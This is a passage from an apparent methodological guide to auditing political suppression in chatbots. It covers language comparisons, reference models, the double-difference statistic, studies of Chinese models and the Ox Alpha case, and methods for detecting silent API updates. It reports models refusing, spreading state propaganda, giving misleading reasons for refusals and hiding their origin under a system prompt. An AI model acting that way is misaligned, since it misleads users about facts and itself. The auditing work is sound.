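|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.3 | 16.1 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 5.1 | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.0 | 19.3 | 14.3 |
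| Qwen-3 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 18.1 |

All four models were more positive in Chinese even about American issues, so part of the rise is unrelated to China as a subject. The last column removes that part, but imperfectly, because Chinese media favour some of the American issues, such as cooperation between China and Russia against the United States.

The remainder is considerably larger for the two Chinese models. Their developers may have used more text from mainland China or trained the models to take a particular position in Chinese. Refusals on Chinese issues also rose when the prompt was in Chinese, from 0.5% to 3.7% for DeepSeek and from 1.7% to 5.3% for Qwen, while the American models' rates barely changed. Censored text alone is a poor explanation for an increase seen only in the Chinese models, although the increase was less than four percentage points for each.

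### Seventeen models on Taiwan

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government, did not evade the question, and used no phrase that endorsed Beijing's claim. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scores measure agreement with one side of a dispute as well as the withholding of information. An answer that fully explained both governments' positions could lose points.

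DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions in both languages. A rule attached to the topic should produce this pattern. On some questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?", Qwen3 Max returned only an error code, which suggests a filter outside the model.

Other models' results changed with the language. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 passed eight questions in Chinese and all ten in English, as we would expect from inherited bias. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all ten in Chinese and eight in English. Ko states that 15 of the 17 models show language bias, but the study's own table shows that only 12 had different results in the two languages.

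DeepSeek Chat had the largest difference, passing five questions in Chinese and only one in English. Ko suggests that Chinese developers deliberately tuned their models' English answers to spread propaganda abroad, but admits this is speculative. The evidence that language made a difference is weak. Ko reports a p-value of 0.046, but it comes from an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions. The result changed on four questions, all in the same direction, and an exact calculation gives a 12.5% chance of that happening if language made no difference. For Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5, the gap was a single question.

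A simpler explanation is that Traditional characters may lead a model towards Taiwanese sources and so improve its Chinese score. Ko acknowledges that the study did not test Simplified characters. If DeepSeek Chat also passed only one question in Simplified, its English answers would no longer look unusual.

### Rules for one language

Questions about Russia provide better evidence that suppression can depend on language without being inherited. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) questioned ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) in Russian, Ukrainian and English. They compared questions about Vladimir Putin's government with ones about the Russian opposition and American and Ukrainian politicians.

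Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Putin, even when Google Search could find the information, so ignorance is an unlikely cause. Training on censored text would more likely make a model praise Putin than refuse to discuss him, so a safeguard that worked differently in Russian is a better explanation. Bard's behaviour generally matched censorship guidelines that Russian authorities had reportedly issued to the search company Yandex. This does not show that Google followed those guidelines, because a broad precaution about elections or war could have a similar effect.

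The chatbots also made false claims more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. Russian censorship doesn't easily explain the errors in Ukrainian. The chatbots may be less capable in Ukrainian, or a bias may have spread to it from Russian, a related language with a similar alphabet.

Yandex's own chatbot, Alice, showed an even sharper contrast. Euronews (2026) describes a study in which Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda claims. The researcher reports in the Kyiv Independent that Alice refused 86% of the questions in English and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers, presumably six out of seven each time. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that Alice was more open in Russian.

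Developers can also deliberately treat one language differently when they choose training data, long before they filter a model's answers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the model's developers filtered Russian-language training text by topic to limit propaganda, because Russian law suppresses alternatives to the official view on certain subjects. An outsider who noticed unusual answers only in Russian might attribute them to inherited bias and miss that the developers' decision was part of the cause.

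### Checking the translation

In back-translation, one person translates a question and another, who has not seen the original, translates it back. If the result differs from the original, the auditor corrects the translation. Ko had two bilingual researchers check the Taiwan questions this way.

Back-translation catches wrong and missing words but can miss a change of tone. For example, English newspapers commonly call the 1989 killings in Beijing a massacre. The Chinese word for "massacre" translates back correctly, but in Chinese it marks the writer more clearly as a critic of the government. A model might react to that signal rather than to the language. Native speakers can catch such problems by reading the questions without the English and judging whether an ordinary user would write them that way.

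Native speakers should check the scoring too. In Lim and Röttger's study, annotators labelled 250 answers in each language and agreed with one another about equally well in English and Chinese. Measured against their labels, the judge scored 0.81 out of 1 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, so its errors are unlikely to explain the gaps between the languages.

A model can be more capable in one language than another even when the translations are perfect, so each language needs its own control topics. Suppose a model includes 90% of the key facts about Turkmen bridges in English and 70% in Turkmen. A 50-point drop on questions about Turkmenistan's president would be a sign of suppression, but a 20-point drop would not, because it matches the drop for bridges. The auditor could also test a language that has as little online text as Turkmen but is spoken in a country with a free press, to see whether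 having little text is enough to make answers about leaders more flattering.

The auditor can also ask the question in Turkmen and request the answer in English. If the English answer includes the facts missing from the Turkmen answer, the omission wasn't due to a lack of knowledge or a failure to process the question. The model may still have left them out because it has difficulty writing Turkmen.

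## What does comparison with other models reveal?

If a chatbot is vague about Turkmenistan's president in every language, the auditor still doesn't know whether any model could do better. The auditor can test this by giving the same prompts to a reference model. A good answer is evidence that a model can answer the question, and refusals show how much caution is normal for questions of that kind.

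*Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* asked models whether the comedian Zhou Libo criticises the Chinese government in his stand-up. GLM, a Chinese model, digressed into the values of the Communist Party and scored 4 for bias, while the French model Mistral scored 1. Without Mistral's answer for comparison, an auditor might have attributed GLM's digression to the obscurity of the subject.

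The auditor has to check the reference model's answers against independent sources, because some models invent answers to almost any question. If the reference model does this, an honest "I don't know" from the audited model looks like suppression.

### The double difference

An audited model may refuse more than the reference simply because it is more cautious about everything. The double difference removes that general caution by comparing gaps instead of rates:

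double difference = (audited model's rate on suspected topics − its rate on control topics) − (reference model's rate on suspected topics − its rate on control topics)

Suppose an auditor asks each model 100 independent questions on suspected topics and 100 on control topics, and counts refusals.

| | Suspected topics | Control topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 36% | 4% | 32 points |
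| Reference model | 3% | 2% | 1 point |

The double difference is 32 − 1 = 31 points. To find the margin of error, the auditor computes p(1 − p)/n for each of the four rates, where p is the rate and n the number of questions, then adds the results and takes the square root:

√(0.36 × 0.64/100 + 0.04 × 0.96/100 + 0.03 × 0.97/100 + 0.02 × 0.98/100) ≈ 0.056

With this standard error of 5.6 points, the 95% interval for the gap extends 1.96 × 5.6 ≈ 11 points on either side, from roughly 20 to 42 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap.

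The reference model matters more when the suspected topics are sensitive for models in general. If the reference had refused 25% of them instead of 3%, the double difference would be only 9 points, with an interval from about −5 to 23. The audited model's refusals would be the same, but most of its gap would look like ordinary caution.

The method assumes that without suppression, both models would have the same gap. This is doubtful when their general caution differs a lot. Suppose the audited model refuses 20% of control topics and 40% of suspected ones, while the reference refuses 2% and 4%. Each model refuses suspected topics twice as often as control topics, so both may be reacting to the topics to the same degree, yet the double difference is 18 points. An auditor should check the ratios too. In the main example, the ratios agree with the double difference, because the audited model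 refused suspected topics nine times as often as control topics and the reference one and a half times as often.

### China's 2023 rules on generative AI

The best-known comparison of this kind, Pan and Xu's *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, examines whether government rules make Chinese models withhold more. The rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image.

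In China, companies must register their algorithms, use lawful training data, and prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining models. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment before it opens to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the rules.

Because the rules also cover training data, they make inherited bias harder to distinguish from targeted suppression. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, according to which the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" while other companies improved their blocking of sensitive content. When a developer drops sources, outsiders see only the resulting gaps in the model's knowledge.

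Later technical standards turned the rules into a test. According to CEIAS, a provider must submit 2,000 questions. The model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, by refusing or by answering within approved limits, and it may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. A developer whose model refused everything political would risk exceeding the 5% limit. The standards therefore reward narrow suppression, which should produce a large double difference. But CEIAS believes companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse innocent questions close to a sensitive subject.

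In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says companies delayed releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators processed the first approvals. He describes those approvals as essentially licences and the current process as closer to registration. Companies still have to run and submit many tests, mostly of political and social content.

### Pan and Xu's nine models

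Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (Llama 2, an uncensored version of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The results for DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from early 2025 and the rest are from 2023, so they may not hold for current models.

The researchers asked each model all 145 questions in each of 100 separate conversations, using a new random order each time. (They could not complete the full 100 at every setting for Ernie Bot.) This gives about 14,500 answers per model, but repeated answers to the same question add little new information. Because each conversation included every question, an early refusal could make later ones more likely, although the random order keeps this from affecting the same questions every time.

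When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models' rates ranged from 0% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to 2.8% for the uncensored Llama 2. The Chinese models also generally wrote shorter answers; BaiChuan's averaged only 172 characters. Their answers were still shorter on average after the researchers excluded refusals.

The third measure was the share of "completely inaccurate" answers, meaning those that missed the key parts of the correct answer. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to state that she is a journalist who was arrested. Pan and Xu left out Llama because it sometimes answered in English. DeepSeek had the highest rate, around 22%, while the GPT models had 6% to 10%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM each had 8.32%, within the GPT models' range. But BaiChuan answered only about 40% of the questions. If its 8.32% is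 a share of all replies, about a fifth of its actual answers were completely inaccurate.

Some of these answers disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was a democracy activist. Other answers left out the main point. One about internet censorship, for example, never mentioned the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. A third group contained made-up information. Pan and Xu treat complete inaccuracy as a sign of censorship but acknowledge that it can also come from a model's lack of knowledge.

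Ignorance could also explain some of the refusals. Pan and Xu identified refusals as short replies containing phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know", so an honest admission of ignorance counts as a refusal. The GPT models almost never refused, but up to 10% of their answers were completely wrong. A model that declined to answer those questions instead would have refused about 10% of the time. Ignorance might therefore account for ChatGLM's refusals, but it is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's refusal rate of 36% or BaiChuan's 60%.

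#### The 30 less-sensitive topics

To test whether the Chinese models were just weaker or built for a different market, Pan and Xu looked separately at the 30 questions, out of 145, that they considered less sensitive. These cover subjects such as regulations, historical events and top leaders, but not dissidents or repression. The Chinese models refused these questions far less often, and the gap with the American models was much smaller. General weakness should have affected the less sensitive questions too.

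This is close to a double difference, but Pan and Xu understate the contrast by comparing the 30 topics with the full set of 145, which includes them. For example, if a model refused 36% of the full set and 10% of the 30, it refused about 43% of the other 115, so the gap would be 33 points instead of 26.

The 30 control topics are less useful for ruling out bias inherited from training data. Pan and Xu checked that information about them was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. The controls are therefore well covered in censored text, while censors often remove the subjects they were compared with. A model that had only learned from censored text would also do better on the controls.

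Every model tested in both Chinese and English refused more often in Chinese, as inherited bias would predict, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't account for all of the difference between the two groups of models. But because inherited bias can spread across languages, the comparison shows that its role is limited without showing how large it is.

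#### Before and after the rules

The ChatGLM version in the study came out before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused far less than the other three Chinese models. Refusal rates differed little between American models released before and after that date. This fits the theory that the rules caused the refusals, but the comparison relies on one early Chinese model from a different developer. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

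The researchers warn that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. It shows a large difference between two groups of models that also differ in much more than the law that applies to them.

The study also covers only answers obtained through APIs. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot's app sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the whole conversation. They also found that DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, a refusal that no list of political topics would have predicted. The reason may be that rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

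### Choosing the reference model

An American model is an easy reference for auditing a Chinese one, but the two differ in training data, skill, general caution and legal setting. A reference more closely related to the audited model differs from it in fewer of these ways.

| Reference | What it helps rule out if it answers normally | What could still explain the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | That no model could answer, or that all models avoid the topic | Training data, skill, general caution |
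| Sibling from the same developer | A rule or skew common to all the developer's models | Differences in size, data or training between the two |
| Base model, before fine-tuning | Ignorance and bias from the original training text | Any later training, deliberate or not, and the service's filters |
| Retrained derivative | A basic inability to handle the topic | Facts or habits added by the retraining |
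| Same weights, run privately | Anything stored in the weights, including inherited bias | Filters, hidden instructions, different settings |

Models from the same developer can behave very differently. In the Oversight Board's study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests for critical material about restrictive jurisdictions, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A rule that Google applies to all its models is therefore unlikely to explain the refusals. If both models had refused, the comparison would not have helped identify the cause, because they can share data, training methods and company policy.

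Models by other developers in the same country are also useful for comparison, since the same law applies to them. In April 2026, CEIAS put 40 questions about each of 37 countries to four Chinese models and measured how often China-related content displaced the answer. For English questions on the ten most sensitive topics, this happened in 41% of Kimi's answers, 35% of DeepSeek's, 14% of Qwen's and 8% of GLM's. The law alone can't explain these differences. The developers may have interpreted it differently or used different data, and the hosting services may have added instructions.

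#### Base models and retrained derivatives

A base model has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, so it may respond to a question with more questions. The auditor therefore needs to phrase the prompt as the start of an article and give the audited model the same opening. If the base model supplies the facts and the audited model doesn't, the suppression probably arose after pretraining. But later training could have made the model cautious in general, so the auditor still needs control topics.

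Even a base model may suppress some topics. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which looks inside models in a way a black-box auditor can't, reports that China-sensitive topics stood out from all others in a base version of Qwen2.5 and ranked in the top 5% of topic groups in a base version of a DeepSeek model. The paper interprets this as behaviour that someone installed, but says the experiment does not prove intent. If that interpretation is right, an auditor who used such a base model as a clean reference would underestimate the suppression.

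Retrained derivatives, such as Perplexity's R1-1776, start from the audited model's own weights, but retraining can add knowledge. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of DeepSeek-R1 that developers retrained on factual answers that the original had suppressed. If such a version describes the Tiananmen crackdown, it may only be repeating its new training examples. The auditor should ask about details that those examples did not contain.

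Retraining may also leave some of the skew in place. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* mentions a China Media Project report that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them.

A model that only learned from the audited model's answers is a much weaker reference than a retrained derivative. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train OpenAI's GPT-OSS in financial reasoning. DeepSeek was heavily censored on Chinese topics, but the student answered like the original GPT-OSS. The student's answers reveal little about what DeepSeek's weights contain, because what it had learned about China came from OpenAI's training. The training examples included no sensitive Chinese content, so a student trained on a teacher's political answers might still inherit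 a skew.

#### The same weights on another computer

Auditors can run a model's published weights privately to separate its behavior from the effects of the service around it. Lipphardt and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3, comparing the model on their own servers with the version available through its API. The filters that delete text in the app explain only part of DeepSeek-R1's censorship, since CEIAS reports that *R1dacted* (2025) also found censorship when the weights were run locally.

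Many auditors lack the hardware to run a large model, so they rent access to one. *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (Reddy, 2026) compared GLM-5.2 through the developer's own chat service and through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. OpenRouter may send a request to any of several hosts, which may use their own instructions or modified versions of the model, so the auditor should choose a specific host and record it. If the developer has not published the weights, outsiders cannot make this comparison and can seldom tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter.

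### The anonymous model Ox Alpha

An auditor can't pick a sibling or base model without knowing where the audited model came from. In August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a developer's name and soon became the most used model there. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* describes how CTGT, an American AI company, identified the model's family before the developer came forward.

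The main evidence came from the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. Model families split the same text differently, and an API normally reports the number of pieces. CTGT sent eleven short probes, including Thai, Arabic, emoji and isolated Chinese characters. Tokenizers differ more on such text than on plain English. All eleven counts matched those of GLM-5, a model family from the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

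davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, had used the same method on another anonymous model in February, reasoning that developers can't easily hide their tokenizer and rarely change it. But a match identifies a family and not necessarily a developer, since anyone who modifies a published GLM model will probably keep its tokenizer.

CTGT therefore looked for other signs. Ox Alpha returned the same distinctive error message as GLM models hosted by Zhipu. Its temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, had the same upper limit as Zhipu's, and users could not turn its reasoning off. The error message was particularly helpful because it suggested that Ox Alpha ran on Zhipu's servers, whereas the tokenizer was evidence only of which model it was. Ox Alpha's own statements about its origin would have been worthless as evidence because its system prompt told it not to reveal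 where it came from.

Two days after CTGT published its findings, Zhipu confirmed that the model was its own. According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), the company launched it as GLM-5.3-Flash.

#### How CTGT tested for censorship

CTGT also ran Ox Alpha through LineageEval, the test it had developed for its work on DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. The test pairs prompts on Chinese subjects with prompts on foreign counterparts, such as the Great Leap Forward famine with the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges from different American companies score every answer from 0 to 100, CTGT's founder explains in *Show HN*, posting as cgorlla. Their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human scores.

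On the 76 main political pairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash's censorship scores averaged 45.45 points higher on Chinese subjects than on foreign ones. CTGT's own report on Ox Alpha, as summarised by Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes online, gives that model an average gap of 7.42 points, about a sixth as large. Seven topics contributed 7.39 of those points. If each topic corresponds to one pair, the average gap on those seven was about 80 points out of 100, so Ox Alpha's low overall average is consistent with heavy censorship of a few topics.

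Ox Alpha answered questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan the same way as GPT-OSS-120B, the American reference model. On Xi Jinping and the legitimacy of Communist Party rule, CTGT could not statistically distinguish Ox Alpha's answers from DeepSeek's. CTGT describes this pattern as a switch, on for some topics and off for others, instead of a tilt across all of them. An audit limited to Xinjiang and Taiwan would therefore have found nothing wrong.

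The contrast among topics is convincing, but the exact list of suppressed topics is less certain. The model refused a question about Liu Xiaobo, then answered it fully on a second try with the same settings, so another run might flag a slightly different set. With only a few pairs per subject, finding no difference from DeepSeek is also weak evidence that the two models behave alike.

The DeepSeek comparison may also mix two kinds of access. In the earlier study, CTGT ran DeepSeek's weights itself because OpenRouter blocked some prompts, but Ox Alpha was available only as a hosted service when CTGT tested it. If CTGT reused the earlier DeepSeek scores, Ox Alpha's results could include the effect of a filter in the hosted service, which DeepSeek's could not. Now that Ox Alpha has been identified, an earlier GLM model would be a good related model to compare it with. Testing a private copy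 of the published weights would show whether the model suppresses the seven topics without Zhipu's service.

CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the company sells distilled models and doesn't use Chinese models to make them. Evidence of hidden restrictions in a popular free Chinese model could help CTGT win customers. However, the company has published LineageEval's prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test.

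### When the reference has the same problem

A double difference measures how unusual the audited model is compared with the reference. If both models suppress a topic equally, the result is zero.

The Oversight Board's results show how much the choice of reference model can matter. On requests for critical material, DeepSeek-V3's refusal rate was 28 points higher for restrictive jurisdictions than for permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4's was 43 points higher, and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. The double difference, DeepSeek's gap minus the reference model's, is therefore 28 points with Grok as the reference and −15 points with Claude. The comparison with Claude makes DeepSeek appear to protect restrictive governments less than is normal.

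Neither reference is clearly the right one. Grok never refused, so it provides no measure of ordinary caution, and xAI may have made it permissive for reasons unrelated to these governments. Claude's refusals may be meant to protect users in dangerous countries, or they may reflect a suppression problem of its own. An auditor should therefore choose several references before seeing any results and report the double difference for each, because an average, such as the 6.5 points for Grok and Claude, would not describe either comparison.

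Adding more models to a comparison doesn't help reveal a skew that all of them learned from similar text. *Model Audit*, an online companion to the work of Waight and colleagues on state media, reports the same pro-government skew in Chinese for every commercial model tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Comparing DeepSeek's answers in Chinese with those of any of the American models would cancel out the part of the skew they share. The comparison is useful for finding what DeepSeek's developer added, but it underestimates how much a Chinese-speaking user misses. To measure that, the auditor should compare the answers with a checklist of facts from independent sources.

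Auditors can also create a gap between models by selecting prompts on which the models already differ. *R1dacted* uses a large set of prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors and other models don't. This set is useful for studying how R1's censorship works, but not for estimating how much more R1 censors than those models.

If an auditor selects questions that one model refused and the other answered, even two identical models will show a gap. Suppose each model refuses 20% of 1,000 questions at random. In one run, the first model will refuse and the second will answer about 160 of them (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8). On those 160 questions, the refusal rates are 100% and 0%. If the auditor asks the same questions again, both rates will return to about 20%. The auditor should therefore calculate the double difference only from new answers.

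## What does comparison between versions of one model reveal?

An earlier version of the audited model is often the closest comparison available. It comes from the same developer, is subject to the same laws and may share most of its training data. If a chatbot described a massacre fully in May and avoids the subject in June, the change is probably not due to a lack of training text about the massacre.

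An auditor comparing versions over time must determine whether the service changed at all and whether it changed more on one topic than on others. Statistical tests that need few resources can answer the first question. The second requires a double difference, which is the change on the suspected topic minus the change on control topics. Here the double difference compares two points in time instead of two models.

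The earlier version is often no longer available for comparison. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) noted that OpenAI kept dated snapshots of its models for only a few months. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) studied five OpenAI models, four of which the company had withdrawn by January 2024. Silent updates give even less warning, because the model or the system around it changes while the name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites technical faults at Anthropic in 2025 that worsened Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

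After an unannounced update, answers saved beforehand are the only reference left. They can also be used to date an unlabelled model. To find out how old one version of OpenAI's moderation tool was, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, sent it inputs that earlier researchers had used in July 2024. The outputs matched, which gave Dai and colleagues a baseline from that month. On their own test texts, the old version flagged 0.3% and its successor 2.4%.

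An archive should hold the full answers, not just scores, so that an auditor can score old and new answers by the same rule. It should also include the exact prompts, settings and dates, and answers on control topics.

### Has the service changed at all?

Two batches of answers to the same prompts always differ somewhat. A two-sample test measures whether the old and new batches differ more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one that works like this:

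1. The auditor fixes a set of prompts and settings and collects several answers to each prompt from both versions. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia for the model to continue, with about ten answers per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. The program averages these counts for pairs within the old batch, pairs within the new batch, and pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the versions is the old average plus the new average, minus twice the mixed average. If nothing has changed, it should be close to zero.
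4. The program shuffles all the answers to each prompt, deals them into two random batches and calculates the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. These distances show what chance alone produces.
5. The share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

For example, two old answers might match at 12 positions on average, two new answers also at 12, and an old and a new answer at 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of at least 6, the p-value is 0.004 and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

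Gao and colleagues checked the test on models they had altered themselves, for instance by storing the weights less precisely. The test's median power, the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. They then used it to compare 31 commercial endpoints (one model offered by one provider) with the weights Meta had published for the same Llama models, and it found differences in 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

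The test can do much worse, though. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried it on smaller models with weights stored less precisely. Its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about the false-alarm rate for such a test. They also found that running the same model on different software could produce a false result.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses token probabilities instead of text. The auditor sends the single letter "x" as a prompt, and the API returns one token and the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the server processes other users' requests at the same time, so the auditor averages many readings and applies a similar shuffle test. In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

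The researchers queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. They could not confirm what had happened. Of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two did not reply. The method also requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter returned.

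The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the output text. At a temperature of 0, a model should always pick the most likely next token, but for some prompts two tokens are practically tied, and tiny numerical fluctuations determine which one appears. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the two answers still appears. The auditor finds these "border inputs" by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, then three new answers to each at every later check.

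Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that one occurred when the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Border inputs must be found separately for each model, and the search succeeded at 78% of the 131 endpoints in the researchers' larger survey.

The table gives the two papers' estimates of what it would cost to query one endpoint hourly for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

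| Method | What it needs | Yearly cost | What it found in live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Output text | $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from published weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints |
| Border inputs | Output text at a temperature near 0 | $2.20 | 8 suspected changes at 53 endpoints |

None of these methods identifies the topic that changed. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test detected the change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning alters weights that the model uses for everything, so even the prompt "x" can reveal an update, but it can't show what the update was for.

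The tests can also miss the suppression an auditor is looking for. For example, a new filter that blocks one politician's name doesn't change the answer to the prompt "x". A topic audit is therefore worth running even without an alarm, and an alarm is a good reason to run one at once.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

A newer version of a model can score lower for reasons other than a lost ability. In July 2023, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Readers took lower scores as a loss of ability, and the study seemed to confirm what many users already believed, that GPT-4 was getting worse.

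One task was to say whether a number was prime, and GPT-4 did much worse at it in June. But Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, none of the four versions was checking the numbers, and only the default guess had changed.

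The study's later text also covers composite numbers and assesses the March version of GPT-4 more favorably, describing it as mostly right about both primes and composites. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement, since Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easy ones. In any case, GPT-4's response to one instruction changed. Asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 points in March but made no difference in June, when it tended to skip the working and answer only yes or no.

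The coding task had a different flaw. Chen and colleagues checked only whether the whole output would run as it stood, not whether the code was correct. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its code to be more helpful, and this made the output count as a failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which comes mostly from expensive pretraining, from behaviour, which developers adjust regularly through cheaper fine-tuning. A model that stops mentioning a fact after an update may therefore still retain it. The auditor can check by asking more directly, or by supplying half of the fact and asking for the rest. However, their retest shows only that the study they retested was not evidence of lost capability, and does not rule out that an update can remove some.

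An audit of suppression can repeat the mistake with the primes. If the right answer to every question about police shootings is "yes, they fired", a new version that has just become more likely to say "no" will seem to deny massacres. Some of the questions should be about protests where the police did not fire.

Refusal rates can also change independently of skill, and can rise in one of a company's models while falling in another. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the share of the study's sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell between March and June, to 5%, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%.

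### AI Watchman

Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to track refusals by topic. It covers 421 topics in 52 categories. Of these topics, 401 come from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 from research on what censors remove from the Chinese web. The researchers matched the topics to 3,121 English Wikipedia articles, used a fixed revision of each so that later edits could not affect the results, and machine-translated them into Chinese.

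Every two weeks, the system sends the articles to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, with "repeat after me:" before each article. DeepSeek gets them in both languages. Every week, OpenAI's moderation tool receives the articles without this prefix.

When a model refuses to repeat a supplied text, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because a model can copy an article about a Uyghur activist even if its training data never mentioned her. Wikipedia's neutral tone also makes it less likely that insults or one-sided wording caused the refusal.

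The method doesn't rule out every innocent explanation, since a model may refuse to copy an article because of its length. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for 69.8% of its refusals, even after the researchers had retried with shortened texts. That reason is doubtful, because GPT-4.1 called the article on the persecution of Uyghurs too long to repeat, yet it repeated longer articles in over 380 cases. Copying tests also provide little evidence of what a model would volunteer if someone simply asked about the Uyghurs.

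Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek was within that range, refusing 2.5% of the articles in English and 2.7% in Chinese. But it refused about 31% of the articles on the Chinese sensitive topics in either language, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

A falling refusal rate can hide a move from hard to soft suppression. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's text about Taiwan. In April it answered, but with its own text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman finds refusals by searching for error codes and stock phrases, so it would flag the February reply but not the April one. The drop in flagging rate from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may likewise not mean less suppression, because OpenAI had deliberately moved from flat refusals towards partial answers and neutral summaries.

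The researchers had to draw up an almost completely new list of stock refusal phrases when GPT-5 arrived. The old list would have missed many refusals, lowering the count without any change in what users received. Since the model is supposed to return the text it was given, an auditor could instead compare the output with the input word by word and measure how much is missing, whatever phrases the model adds.

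### The shifts on Israel and abortion

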